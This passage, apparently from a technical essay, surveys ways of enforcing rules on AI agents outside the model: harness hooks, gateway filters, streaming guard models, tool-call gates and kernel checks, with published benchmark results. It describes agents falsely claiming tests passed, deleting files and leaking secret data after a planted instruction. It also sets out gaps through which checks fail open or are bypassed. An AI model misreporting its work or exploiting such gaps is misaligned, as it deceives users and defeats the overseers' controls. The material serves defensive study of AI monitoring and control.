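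Audio-only replies are another exception, because the text that `message_sending` provides may be a hidden transcript of the speech. Rewriting the transcript doesn't change the recording, so a plugin that finds a key in the transcript has to cancel the message. Like any check before delivery, these hooks protect the reader only if a live preview hasn't already shown the text. OpenClaw's description of the hooks doesn't mention previews.

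### The host sets the limit

These harnesses differ in what they let a plugin do, and a single harness can offer some hooks that can enforce rules and others that can't. OpenClaw has plugin hooks and also simpler, file-based hooks, whose return values can't block, cancel or rewrite anything. Someone who had tried only the file-based hooks would reasonably conclude that add-on code in OpenClaw can't enforce rules.

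Changes to Claude Code have also expanded what plugins can enforce. According to *Hooks*, a third-party guide from Scripps AI Enablement, the MessageDisplay hook arrived in version 2.1.152, on 27 May 2026. Anthropic had added a point at which Claude Code calls outside code, so a plugin could now keep a key off the screen without any change to the model or the servers that run it. The later `onFailure` setting allowed some checks that could only fail open to fail closed.

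Anthropic now also lets plugins register functions that run inside Claude Code's process and can draw on the screen. It calls such plugins "mods". Before their release, the blog claudefa.st reported that version 2.1.260 contained the code for what is apparently the same feature, switched off by default.

Premise 2 mistakes the limits of particular harnesses for a property of plugins in general. A plugin in OpenClaw receives the finished reply and can still keep it from reaching the reader. Limits set by the host do still constrain users, though. If a company uses Claude Code interactively, no combination of the three text hooks will reliably keep malformed replies off its developers' screens, and the fact that OpenClaw works differently doesn't solve that problem.

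### The four rules

The table shows how these hooks handle the four test rules. "Enforced" means a breach doesn't reach the reader even if the model ignores the rule. "Hidden" means a breach disappears from the screen but remains in the transcript and the model's history. "Nudged" means the hook only prompts the model to follow the rule. Every entry assumes that the scripts work and handle failures as far as the harness allows.

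| Rule | Claude Code, interactive | A program that shows only checked replies | OpenClaw's delivery hooks |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Never print a key | Hidden | Enforced | Enforced |
| Always return JSON | Nudged | Enforced | Enforced, if the reply goes out as one message |
| Never delete files without approval | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Never claim tests passed when none ran | Nudged; familiar phrases hidden | Enforced for phrases the check recognises | Enforced for phrases the check recognises |

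For the JSON rule, it matters how much text a hook receives at a time. In an interactive session, MessageDisplay passes on a few lines per call, so most of the object is already on the screen when the last line arrives. A Stop hook can run a parser on the complete reply and send Claude the exact error, which is much more useful than a general reminder about valid JSON. But the faulty version has already appeared by then, and because of the eight-round limit, the final version may be faulty too. JSON usually goes to another program, which has to parse it anyway and can reject it if it is invalid.

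None of the text hooks suits the deletion rule. MessageDisplay doesn't fire for a message that contains only a tool call, and a Stop hook runs after the folder is gone. UserPromptSubmit could block any prompt that mentions deleting files, but the developer in the example has a legitimate reason to ask for a deletion, and Claude might delete files that nobody mentioned. This rule needs a check on the tool call, such as the PreToolUse hook that blocked `rm -rf` earlier.

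To enforce the rule about tests, the scripts need a record of test runs. A PostToolUse script can write a line to a log whenever a test command succeeds, and a companion hook for failed tools can log the commands that fail. This log is more reliable than Claude Code's transcript file, which may not yet include the latest messages when a hook reads it. A Stop script can then compare the log with the final reply. If Claude writes "All tests pass" and the log is empty, the script sends Claude back to run the tests.

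Claude will often do so, but the developer may already have read the false claim and moved on. MessageDisplay could check the same log and replace the sentence with "no test run recorded", but only for wordings that whoever wrote the script thought of. A program or an OpenClaw plugin that withholds whole replies has the same difficulty recognising the claim, but it can block the reply once it does.

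A developer can avoid the wording problem by applying the rule to something a script controls instead of to the text. Claude Code keeps a list of tasks, and a hook called TaskCompleted runs when Claude tries to mark one as done. Anthropic's example script runs the test suite and blocks the change if the tests fail. Claude can still write that everything passed, but it can't mark the task as complete until the tests pass.

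## Filters that hold text back before delivery

A gateway receives the model's reply before the harness does, so it doesn't depend on which hooks the harness offers. Text the gateway removes never reaches the screen. It also stays out of the transcript and the conversation that the harness sends with the next request, which Claude Code's display hook can't achieve. An application that calls the provider directly can run the same kind of filter in its own code.

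### Releasing only checked text

A hosted model streams its response as small events, most of which carry a few characters. A filtering gateway adds each event's text to a buffer, checks the buffer, then sends the checked text to the harness in new events and keeps the rest. When a check fails, the gateway can remove the offending words and continue, or close the connection to the provider and send a fixed message in place of the remaining text.

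A filter like this holds text in a buffer until the text passes a check, so it fails closed by default. If the guard model crashes, the reply stops arriving. The filter fails open only if someone has set it to release text after a timeout.

The gateway can check the rule about secret keys with a pattern, and the length of a key determines how much text it must hold. Suppose every key has 40 characters. The gateway searches the buffer for a complete key and, if it finds none, releases everything except the last 39 characters. A key's first character can't be released until all 40 are in the buffer, and by then the pattern matches. No part of the key gets out, whereas the simple halting monitor described earlier let "KEY-7Q" onto the screen. In ordinary English, 39 characters are about ten tokens, so if the model writes 60 tokens a second, the reader is about a sixth of a second behind.

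This guarantee covers only text in the format of a key. If the model writes the key backwards or puts a space between the characters, the pattern doesn't match. The gateway also has to check requests, because once a tool has read the configuration file, the harness sends the key with every later request. Applying the same pattern there can remove the key before the model reads it.

### What the wait costs

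Rules about meaning, such as those against medical advice or insults, usually need a guard model because a pattern can't recognise either. A guard model takes longer than a pattern and needs more text to judge. Whoever sets up the filter has to choose how much text to check at a time.

A model that generates 60 tokens a second takes 10 seconds to produce a 600-token reply. If the gateway holds the whole reply and then checks it for half a second, the reader sees nothing for 10.5 seconds. If the gateway instead holds pieces of 30 tokens and each check takes 0.2 seconds, the first piece is complete after 0.5 seconds and reaches the reader after 0.7.

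The remaining checks cost the reader almost nothing, because the model writes the next piece while the guard checks the current one. Let *g* be the time it takes to generate a piece and *c* the time it takes to check one. If the guard checks one piece at a time, piece number *k* reaches the reader at

$$t_k = \begin{cases} kg + c & \text{if } c \le g \\ g + kc & \text{if } c > g \end{cases}$$

With *g* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2, the twentieth and last piece arrives after 10.2 seconds, slightly before the whole-reply filter delivers anything. A guard that takes 0.8 seconds per piece falls further behind with each one and finishes after 16.5 seconds, unless the gateway runs several checks at once.

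In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the same effect for a guard that checks one sentence at a time. They replayed replies in 16 chunks. The replies averaged 160 tokens, and each check took 36 milliseconds on average. A single check at the end added 36 milliseconds to the total time, while pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds. When the guard checked each chunk while the model wrote the next one, the added time was 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. It rose to 102.5 milliseconds at 320 tokens a second, where the model wrote faster than the guard could check. These figures cover only the guard's computation, and a guard on another server would add network delay.

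To enforce some rules, such as those about JSON and source lines, a filter must hold the whole reply. Most rules about harmful content can be checked on smaller pieces, but these are harder to judge. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a reply that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. Stopping the reply there may block a chemistry lesson, but waiting may let the procedure through.

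A guard is somewhat more accurate when it waits for the complete reply. Alibaba's Qwen team trained two versions of one guard, one that checks complete replies and one that checks text as it streams. Lenin and colleagues list both versions' average F1 scores on six English test sets. F1 combines the share of harmful replies that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The largest complete-reply model scored 83.6, and the largest streaming model scored 80.4.

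### A gateway plugin that reads the whole reply

Kong's *Deny only responses* describes a plugin for Kong's gateway that analyses the full response and blocks it if its meaning is too close to a forbidden subject. The administrator lists the subjects in ordinary words. The example has ten, including malware, phishing and "Content unrelated to work, such as entertainment or dating". The plugin allows any response that matches none of them.

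The plugin compares meanings using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers (1,024 in Kong's example) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The administrator sets how close a match must be and can apply the plugin to all traffic or only to a particular service, route or consumer.

The plugin needs only the model's text, and replies it blocks never leave the gateway. Kong's Prompt Decorator, discussed earlier, can only add instructions to the prompt.

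Closeness in meaning is a crude test, though. A guide to writing malware and a guide to removing it cover much of the same subject, so a threshold that reliably stops the first may also stop the second. If the plugin compares the reply as a whole, one forbidden paragraph in a long, otherwise harmless answer may barely change the result. The method also doesn't suit any of the four test rules. "All tests pass" and "Not all tests pass" are close in meaning by this measure, and a secret key has no meaning to compare.

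If another company hosts the embedding model, the check also sends the reply to that company. Kong's example uses an OpenAI embedding model, so OpenAI would receive replies that another provider's model generated.

### Checking before or after release

Some cloud services let the customer choose when the check happens. According to Amazon's documentation, Bedrock Guardrails, a filtering service in Amazon's cloud, has two modes for streamed replies. In synchronous mode, the default, the service buffers one or more chunks and checks them before sending them. In asynchronous mode, it sends each chunk immediately and checks it in the background. If it finds a violation, it blocks the chunks that follow. Amazon warns that users may see inappropriate text in asynchronous mode, which also doesn't support masking sensitive information.

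Only synchronous mode checks text before delivery. Suppose an asynchronous filter checks pieces of 30 tokens and takes 0.2 seconds for each. While it checks a bad piece, the model writes another 12 tokens, so the user may see 42 tokens before the stream stops, enough for a complete secret key. Asynchronous checking can still be sensible for a rule such as one against long off-topic answers, where the first sentence does little harm.

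### Guard models built for streams

An ordinary guard model learns from complete replies, so it isn't trained to judge partial ones. Several recent guards learn from partial replies instead, and they differ mainly in what they learn to detect.

The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduced Qwen3Guard-Stream, which the later projects use as a baseline. It labels every token of a reply as safe, controversial or unsafe. To train it, the team had to find the token at which each unsafe reply turned unsafe. They had several models continue the reply from each token, and they marked the token as suspect if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. But a harmless beginning can also have harmful continuations, so another model then judged only the text up to that token. The first token to fail both tests became the boundary, and it and every token after it got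 the same label.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained their guard, StreamGuard, to forecast harm instead of detecting the boundary. For a partial reply they sampled *M* = 16 continuations, four from each of four models. A whole-reply guard gave each completed reply a harm score *h* between 0 and 1, and the average became the training target:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} h_m$$

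If 12 of the 16 continuations score 1 and the rest score 0, the target is 0.75. If a reply begins "To build a bomb, first you must", a guard that looks for the boundary may still label it safe because it contains no instructions yet, while StreamGuard should already give it a high score. When text is held back, forecasting is useful because it can trigger a block before the model has written the dangerous part.

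SentGuard, a guard by Yu and colleagues, checks a response one sentence at a time. A buffer holds tokens until punctuation closes the sentence, and only sentences that pass go to the user. The training set contained 62,000 complete and partial conversations, with extra examples from around the sentence where harm first appears. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, the final version caught 89% of harmful replies within two sentences, compared with 61% for a version trained only on complete conversations.

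*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the number of harmless replies that a streaming guard stops. In the paper's example, a guard may block a text on preventing overdoses at the word "overdose". FreoStream uses the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream as its first guard. When this guard flags a token, a second version of it, trained to reason, predicts how the reply will continue and then gives its own verdict. FreoStream blocks the reply only if both verdicts are "unsafe". The second check runs while the model continues to write, and may produce up to 1,024 tokens. To prevent leaks, a gateway therefore has to hold the text until the second verdict arrives, and the reader will notice a pause.

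HaloGuard 2.0 is a small guard model from the company Astroware AI. At each token, it estimates the probability that the reply so far is unsafe. The stream stops if that probability reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two tokens in a row. The lower threshold requires two tokens so that a single odd word doesn't end the reply.

None of these guards needs the weights, scores or internal states of the model it monitors. SentGuard judges sentences and the others judge individual tokens, but a gateway that has only text can split it into tokens with the guard's own vocabulary. Kavumba and colleagues also transferred their training data to guards with other vocabularies by attaching the scores to stretches of text rather than token positions. Wang and colleagues tested FreoStream on replies from GPT-4o, whose internal states are not available to outsiders. Some other streaming guards read the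 activations of the model writing the reply, which ties them to that model.

### How often they stop a reply in time

The published results come from different tests, so the rows of this table don't form a ranking. But the two results from Kavumba and colleagues are directly comparable.

| Guard | Reported by | Harmful replies | Harmless replies stopped |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (largest, strict setting) | Kavumba and colleagues | 89.9% caught on time, 2.2% late, 7.9% missed | 4.6% |
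| StreamGuard (largest) | Kavumba and colleagues | 92.6% caught on time, 2.5% late, 4.9% missed | 4.5% |
| SentGuard | Yu and colleagues | 90.5% caught within the first two sentences | 7.4% |
| FreoStream | Wang and colleagues | 12.5% of attacks on GPT-4o and 6.4% on DeepSeek-R1 still succeeded | 7.2% and 9.4% |
| HaloGuard 2.0 (English) | Lenin and colleagues | 80.5% caught at some point | 14.3% |

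Kavumba and colleagues used 813 harmful replies with the first harmful sentence marked, and counted an alarm as "on time" if the guard raised it by the end of that sentence. If a gateway holds each sentence until the guard has read all of it, the reader gets no harmful sentence in 92.6% of these cases and at least one in the rest. Without such a hold, even an on-time alarm may come after the reader has seen most of the sentence. Lenin and colleagues acknowledge that every harmful reply HaloGuard catches has already released some harmful tokens, and they advise holding back a short buffer for the most severe rules.

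The figure for SentGuard measures something different because it counts sentences from the start of the reply rather than from the start of the harm. If the first sentence is harmful and the guard reacts to the second, the test records a success even though the first sentence has already reached the reader. It records a failure to react within two sentences if the harm begins in the fifth sentence and the guard stops it immediately.

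More seriously, a guard can do well on some of these tests without checking the reply. In 91% of the examples in Kavumba and colleagues' timing test, the harmful sentence came first. A guard that checked only the user's question, and flagged the reply whenever the question sounded dangerous, would often be on time.

Lenin and colleagues found that an early version of their own guard worked much like this. They built 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same question, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The early guard handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, by flagging just the harmful reply. It flagged both replies in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%, and it never flagged the safe reply alone. On the harmful replies, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. A guard that behaves this way is in effect checking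 the input, but only after the reply has started.

Further training on matched pairs improved the guard but lowered its score on the standard test sets, so the released version averages the old and new weights. In an earlier round of this work, the averaged guard detected 47.6% of the points where a reply turned harmful, and the retrained guard detected 72.6%. Buyers who compare guards by overall score would have picked the one that was worse at detecting harm that begins partway through a reply.

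StreamGuard probably relies less on the question. It wrongly stopped only 4.5% of the harmless replies in XSTest, a test set full of harmless text that uses the same words as dangerous requests. A guard that reacted to alarming questions would have stopped more.

HaloGuard's results may also be inflated because its developers used its mistakes on the six test sets to design the extra training, and chose its two thresholds on the same sets. They did keep the test replies and near copies out of the training data. When they chose the thresholds on one half of each set and tested on the other half, the F1 score fell only from 83.6 to 83.3. This rules out a large effect from the thresholds, but not from the way the training was designed.

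### Which harmless replies they stop

The rate of false alarms depends heavily on the test. Yu and colleagues measured the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream on five test sets and found that it stopped 3.8% of harmless replies on XSTest and 15.3% on Safe-RLHF. Wang and colleagues tested it on harmless requests chosen because models tend to refuse them. On one such set, it stopped 22.7% of GPT-4o's replies and 28.3% of DeepSeek-R1's. These differences for a single guard are larger than most differences between guards. Ordinary office traffic contains fewer alarming words than these test sets, so it should produce fewer false alarms, but a company can learn its own rate only by testing its own traffic.

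The test labels are also open to dispute. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors made by an intermediate version of HaloGuard. They judged that the test labels were wrong in about 19% of them, and that about 18% came from a disagreement over what the policy should forbid.

Developers can usually reduce false alarms only by letting more harmful replies through. When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the worst of the sampled continuations instead of the average, it caught 95.1% of harmful replies on time but stopped 6.8% of the harmless ones in XSTest. When they trained it on the mildest continuation, the figures fell to 82.5% and 4.1%.

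FreoStream's second check offers the best trade-off in these results. With GPT-4o as the model, it cut wrongly blocked replies from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the share of successful attacks rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%. The check adds a delay whenever the first guard raises an alarm. An attacker can keep rewording a request until one version gets past both guards, and researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, some filters of this kind must fail.

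Checking a reply in many pieces creates many chances for a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless replies of *n* pieces that it stops is

$$1 - (1 - a)^n$$

A false-alarm rate of 0.2% per piece stops about 3.9% of harmless 20-piece replies. A guard with the same rate per token would stop about 70% of harmless 600-token replies, so several token-level guards wait for two alarms in a row. If errors are independent, that rule would reduce the 70% to about 0.24%.

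Real errors are correlated. A guard that wrongly flags the third sentence in a text on overdoses will probably flag the fourth as well. The total therefore grows more slowly than the formula predicts, but waiting for a second alarm also helps less. The percentages in the table already refer to whole replies, so they don't need this correction.

False alarms matter most where harmful replies are rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and a guard catches 95% of the harmful replies but also stops 4.5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 replies, it stops 95 harmful ones and about 4,500 harmless ones. Even if the false-alarm rate were a tenth as high on ordinary traffic, most of the replies it stopped would be harmless.

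### The objection that this comes after generation

Rules against revealing keys or giving dangerous instructions protect the reader, so a filter can apply them after the model has produced the forbidden text, as long as the gateway holds each response until it passes. That is too late to enforce a rule about what the model may generate.

A filter that works piece by piece also weakens the sceptics' third premise, that only the inference layer acts while the model is producing the text. SentGuard checks one sentence while the model is writing the next, and a gateway can close the connection before the reply is finished, though neither can choose the next word.

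The objection is right about the wasted computation. If the gateway checks only complete replies, the model generates all 600 tokens of an answer that the gateway then discards. Checking the reply during generation avoids some of this waste. Yu and colleagues report that SentGuard classified harmful replies after 5% to 27% of the tokens, depending on the test set, which avoided an average of 64 to 451 tokens per reply. With a hosted model, the customer saves money this way only if the provider stops generating and charging when the gateway closes the connection.

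The objection is also right that a filter can't write a better answer. It can replace a key with "[removed]" because the rest of the sentence still makes sense. If the JSON is malformed or the medical advice is dangerous, only a model can supply a good replacement. The gateway can request another attempt, but it can't make it better than the first. In the example with 600 tokens, a reader whose first answer fails the check waits 21 seconds for the second.

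Holding the whole reply until it passes the guard at least keeps the reader from seeing a failed attempt. If the gateway sends the reply in pieces of 30 tokens, the reader may have read the first eleven by the time the guard rejects the twelfth. A new attempt would probably start differently and contradict what is already on the screen. The gateway could ask the model to continue from the last approved sentence, if the provider allows a request to supply the beginning of a reply. Otherwise it has to stop with a notice, leaving the reader with an incomplete answer.

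## Checks on tool calls before they run

A tool call does nothing until the harness runs it, and the harness can't run it until the call is complete. A check can therefore examine the whole call before it has any effect. The model already has to wait for the result, so the check fits into that pause, whereas a filter on text has to make the reader wait or let some words through unchecked.

Tool calls are the strongest counterexample to the claim that plugins can't enforce rules. If the harness refuses to run a call, the call can't delete anything, even if the model's training or a hostile web page led the model to attempt it.

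Tool calls are also easier to judge than prose. A call to cancel a flight booking has a fixed name and a field for the booking number, so a check can look up that number in the airline's database before allowing or blocking the call.

### How a hook refuses a command

Claude Code checks tool calls before they run with the PreToolUse hook, which blocked the `rm -rf /tmp/build` command described earlier. In that example, Anthropic filters calls in two stages before the script runs. A matcher selects calls to Bash, the tool that runs shell commands. A second condition, `Bash(rm *)`, keeps only commands that start with `rm`, so the script doesn't run for `npm test`.

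When the script denies the command, Claude receives the reason "Destructive command blocked by hook". Claude can then propose another call, which the hook also checks. Plugin hooks also run when a subagent (a helper session that Claude starts for part of a task) calls a tool. The hook doesn't run on calls to one built-in tool, EndConversation.

The script only roughly matches the rule "never delete files without approval". It blocks the deletion of a folder even if the developer has approved it. It leaves `rm file.txt` to the ordinary permission procedure, so the rule holds for that command only if the procedure requires a person's approval. The script also recognises only one spelling of one command. Anthropic gives Windows users a second pattern because PowerShell deletes files with `Remove-Item`.

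### Whether refusals help the agent finish

A refusal protects the folder but may leave the task unfinished. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) measured this in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where one model acts as a customer-service agent, another plays the customer, and a program checks whether the final database is correct. The airline's tools can cancel a booking even when the airline's policy forbids it, because the policy exists only as text for the model. When the agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error.

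The researchers added four gates, which are short functions that run before any call that would change the database:

$$g(\text{tool}, \text{arguments}, \text{database}) \to \{\text{allow}, \text{reject}\}$$

A gate can read the database but can't change it, and it doesn't call a model. One gate rejects cancellations that the fare rules forbid. The others check baggage changes, reject any change to the number of passengers, and reject changes to a record that the agent hasn't read. When a gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason instead of the tool's result.

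Over 50 tasks with five runs each, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with fifteen fresh runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent could complete five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks on which a gate rejected something. Success there rose by 19.2 points, against 5.0 points on the other 24, which could be chance. Weighted by the number of tasks, these add up to the overall gain:

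$$0.52 \times 19.2 + 0.48 \times 5.0 \approx 12.4$$

In one task, the customer tells a false story to get a forbidden cancellation. With the gates, the agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs of each set-up. Without them, it did so in at most one of the 16. A stricter prompt probably wouldn't have helped, because the model already had the rule but relied on false information, while the gate read the facts from the database.

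A gate always produces the same result for the same input, but that result can be wrong. The cancellation gate rejected 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate rejected 42, but a correct solution would have included 40 of them. When Reddy and colleagues removed gates one at a time from a larger set of five, only removing the cancellation gate lowered success. On another task, the agent repeatedly hit the same refusal and never finished.

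The results have other weak points. The researchers wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same tasks, and they didn't test whether repeating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they ran that experiment only once. The gates also let a tool call through if their code crashes, which would be a poor choice for a rule about deleting files.

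### Rules about what came before

The acceptability of a call can depend on its history. An email to an outside address is harmless if it summarises a public document, and a leak if it contains a secret file. FORGE, the system that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, keeps track of this. It records every message, tool call and result, and notes which earlier events could have influenced each one. Before an action runs, FORGE applies rules in Datalog, a logic language for databases. The rule against leaks is

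$$\text{Deny}(a) \leftarrow \text{ExternalSend}(a) \wedge \text{Tainted}(a) \wedge \text{HasSecret}(a)$$

This rule denies action *a* if it sends something outside and depends on both untrusted material and something secret. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on any tainted event, and secrecy spreads the same way.

If an agent reads a vendor's document that contains a hidden instruction, then reads an internal file and tries to email an outsider, FORGE denies the email because it depends on both documents. FORGE doesn't have to detect the hidden instruction or determine whether the model obeyed it. In a small test of this kind, an agent prompted not to leak data sent top-secret data to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it sent none in five trials of each of three configurations, and it still completed the harmless version of the task every time.

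The guarantee has conditions much like Schneider's. Every relevant action must pass through FORGE, the record of events must be accurate, and the policy must express what its author meant. Palumbo and colleagues also let a language model translate ordinary English into Datalog, but they don't guarantee the translation.

A strict rule about history also blocks legitimate work. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against hostile instructions in their tools' results, attacks succeeded in 14.1% of runs when GPT-4o used a standard defence that repeats the user's request. Adding FORGE cut this to 0.9%, but the agent's success on harmless tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%, a net loss of about a quarter of the tasks it had been able to do.

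On the τ²-bench airline tasks, where the rules came from the airline's policy, FORGE raised average success across three large models from 74.7% to 81.5%, though one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did slightly worse. The median decision took less than a millisecond.

AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful if the agent merely attempts the forbidden call. When Palumbo and colleagues counted attacks whose calls FORGE had fully blocked as failures, the attack success rate fell to 0.2%. The remaining successes involved the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check in this set-up. A company using such a system would still need a filter on the text.

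### Proving that the check is correct

A mistake in the checking code can undo the whole arrangement. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, tried to rule out such mistakes with a mathematical proof. A user states a rule in ordinary language. A language model turns it into a function *p* and a set of formal conditions, and a program verifier then tries to prove

$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p\; \{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

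This means that if the conditions *C*<sub>pre</sub> hold before the function runs, the conditions *C*<sub>post</sub> hold when it ends. If the proof fails, the verifier returns the error and the model revises its work. The finished function then checks each action the agent proposes.

The proof covers only the function. A language model writes the conditions, so a person has to confirm that they express the rule. A language model also extracts the function's inputs from the agent's data during each run, and a wrong input can make a correct function give a wrong verdict.

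On Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents, VeriGuard cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9% to 0% and raised the agent's success at its own tasks from 42.1% to 63.3%. It isn't clear that formal verification contributed much. When VeriGuard's parts were added one by one, the attack success rate had already fallen to 0% before the formal verification step. A simpler guard that asked a language model whether each action broke the policy also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks.

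The difference in completed tasks depends largely on what happens after a check finds a violation. Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
| :- | -: | -: |
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the agent's whole action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call, without a reason | 0% | 44.6% |
| Tell the agent and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
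| Block the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

In the fourth row, which relies on influence alone, more than a tenth of the attacks succeeded. Adding the block stopped them all. The message to the agent did not make any attack impossible, but it accounts for nearly all of the gain in completed tasks. Claude Code's PreToolUse example combines the block and the message by denying the command and telling Claude why.

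### Checks in the operating system

A short command can start a program that does far more than the command shows. A hook in the harness reads the command, but the operating system handles every file deletion and network connection that follows, whichever program requests it. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts its checks there, attaching rules to hooks in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In effect, it is a plugin for the operating system. Its rules can cover the agent and every program the agent starts, directly or indirectly.

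A rule can do one of three things. Only "block" strictly acts before an operation takes effect, by preventing it. "Kill" ends the program after the operation, and "notify" only sends the agent a message.

Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents and found 1,361 rules. Of these, 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style. Another 38% concerned the contents of files, which ordinary code-checking tools handle better. The remaining 45% concerned operations such as running a command or changing a file, and about a third of those depended on the order of events or the flow of data, as in "run tests before committing". Software outside the model could therefore check whether agents followed most of the rules. The sample was skewed towards projects about AI agents, and rules for a customer chat would probably concern wording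 more often.

Zheng and colleagues then tested 38 of these rules on 190 recorded sessions, some compliant and some not. They counted a session as correct if the agent ended up following the rule and the system didn't wrongly disturb a compliant session. ActPlane was correct in 75.8% of sessions. Three checks at the level of tool calls (a language model, pattern matching, and a system that tracks information) scored between 45.3% and 48.9%. All four did about equally well when the tool call itself broke the rule, but ActPlane did better when the forbidden effect occurred inside another program.

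A language model judged these outcomes, though the researchers reviewed a sample. Language models also translated the rules for every system except the language-model filter. ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 compliant sessions, 17 of them because the translator had made a rule too broad.

Giving a reason for a refusal mattered here as well. When the same engine returned only a generic error message, the agent ended up complying in 27 of the 114 sessions that contained a violation, compared with 86 when it received an explanation. The engine detected about three quarters of the violations in both cases.

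In a second test, on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, an unprotected agent did something unsafe in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. It missed the other 28, including harmful messages, harmful file contents, and changes inside other services, which its hooks on the agent's machine didn't detect. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9%. In the heaviest test, compiling the Linux kernel, the slowdown stayed below 8.4% even with 100 rules.

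### How much each position covers

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, then worked out which of them each of eight arrangements can check. The paths include a call to a tool inside the harness, a command that starts a program, and a call to a tool server (a separate program that offers tools to the harness).

| Position of the check | Paths checked | Further paths checked in some set-ups |
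| :- | -: | -: |
| No check | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | 1 | 3 |
| The same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | 4 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network connections blocked | 3 | 4 |
| The harness's own permission check | 5 | 1 |
| Harness and gateway together | 5 | 1 |
| Policy engine at the harness's tool hook | 5 | 1 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 1 |

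The two arrangements that block direct network connections close one more path, without checking what is sent over it. Five of the 15 paths can be checked only in the kernel, so combining a gateway with the harness doesn't help with those. A check in the kernel misses one path, a tool that works entirely in the harness's memory, but a check in the harness covers it.

A check in the kernel covers more operations than one in the harness, but with less context. It receives file paths, network addresses and the history of programs, but not the tool's name or the conversation that led to the call, both of which are available in the harness. A rule such as "the agent may delete only what the user mentioned" therefore needs the harness, while "nothing under this folder may disappear" suits the kernel.

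These counts describe what checks at each position could cover, and a product at that position may cover less. Toyoda and colleagues ran actions on only four of the 15 paths and derived the results for the rest by analysis. When they measured ActPlane, eight of 15 test actions reached none of its checks, because it has no hook for some of the operations that a kernel could check. The count also gives every path equal weight, although an agent may use a few of them for nearly all its work. And "checked" means only that an action reaches a check, which may still wrongly allow or block it.

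### Content and tools that bypass the harness's hook

A PreToolUse hook can stop Claude from reading a file with a tool, but some text enters the prompt without a tool call, such as when the user mentions a file with @. Anthropic's list of Claude Code events also includes loading a project's instruction files, which happens at the start of a session and sometimes later, and expanding a user's commands into longer prompts. A separate hook can block that expansion. A rule about what Claude may read therefore needs more than one hook, while rules about its actions depend mainly on tool calls.

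The harness can't block calls to tools that run on the provider's servers, such as Anthropic's web search, because it receives each call only after it has run. If a search query contains a secret key, the search has already sent the key out by then. The customer can leave the search tool switched off, but can't use the harness to allow or block individual searches.

Some tool calls have to be checked at the provider because the customer's own harness can't refuse them. Toyoda and colleagues cite Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service for building agents, which checks tool calls and their results on Microsoft's side. Anthropic's inference hooks can likewise send some calls to a customer's security server. For these tools, sceptics who say that only the inference layer can enforce rules are partly right. But the code that refuses a call still acts on a finished request from the model, and it doesn't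 need the model's weights or its scores for the next token.

A permitted call can also serve a bad purpose. Toyoda and colleagues mention several published attacks in which an agent does harm without exceeding its authority. An agent with permission to send email can send a misleading one, and a developer can approve deleting a folder that holds the only copy of something. FORGE partly addresses this by checking what influenced the call, but no rule about paths and recipients can establish whether the email is honest, because that requires judging its meaning, as it does for text.

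### The deletion rule in three places

In the build-folder example, the developer asked the model to delete one folder. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether that request counts as approval, and whether overwriting a file counts as deleting it.

The harness is the best place to ask for approval because the developer is there to give it. A PreToolUse script can stop deletions outside an agreed folder and leave the rest to the permission procedure, which can show the developer the exact command. This protection depends on the harness. It is lost if the script crashes and the harness lets the call through, or if the developer switches to a coding tool without such a hook.

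A rule in the operating system still applies in both cases. Zheng and colleagues describe a real project where a local folder is linked directly to online storage, so deleting a file there deletes the stored original. Their rule blocks the agent, and any program it starts, from deleting anything under that folder. The rule applies only to the agent's programs, so a developer who approves a deletion can carry it out in a separate terminal. The rule has to name the folders it protects, since compilers and test suites delete temporary files all the time. It also works only if the agent can't change the kernel or the rules loaded before it started.

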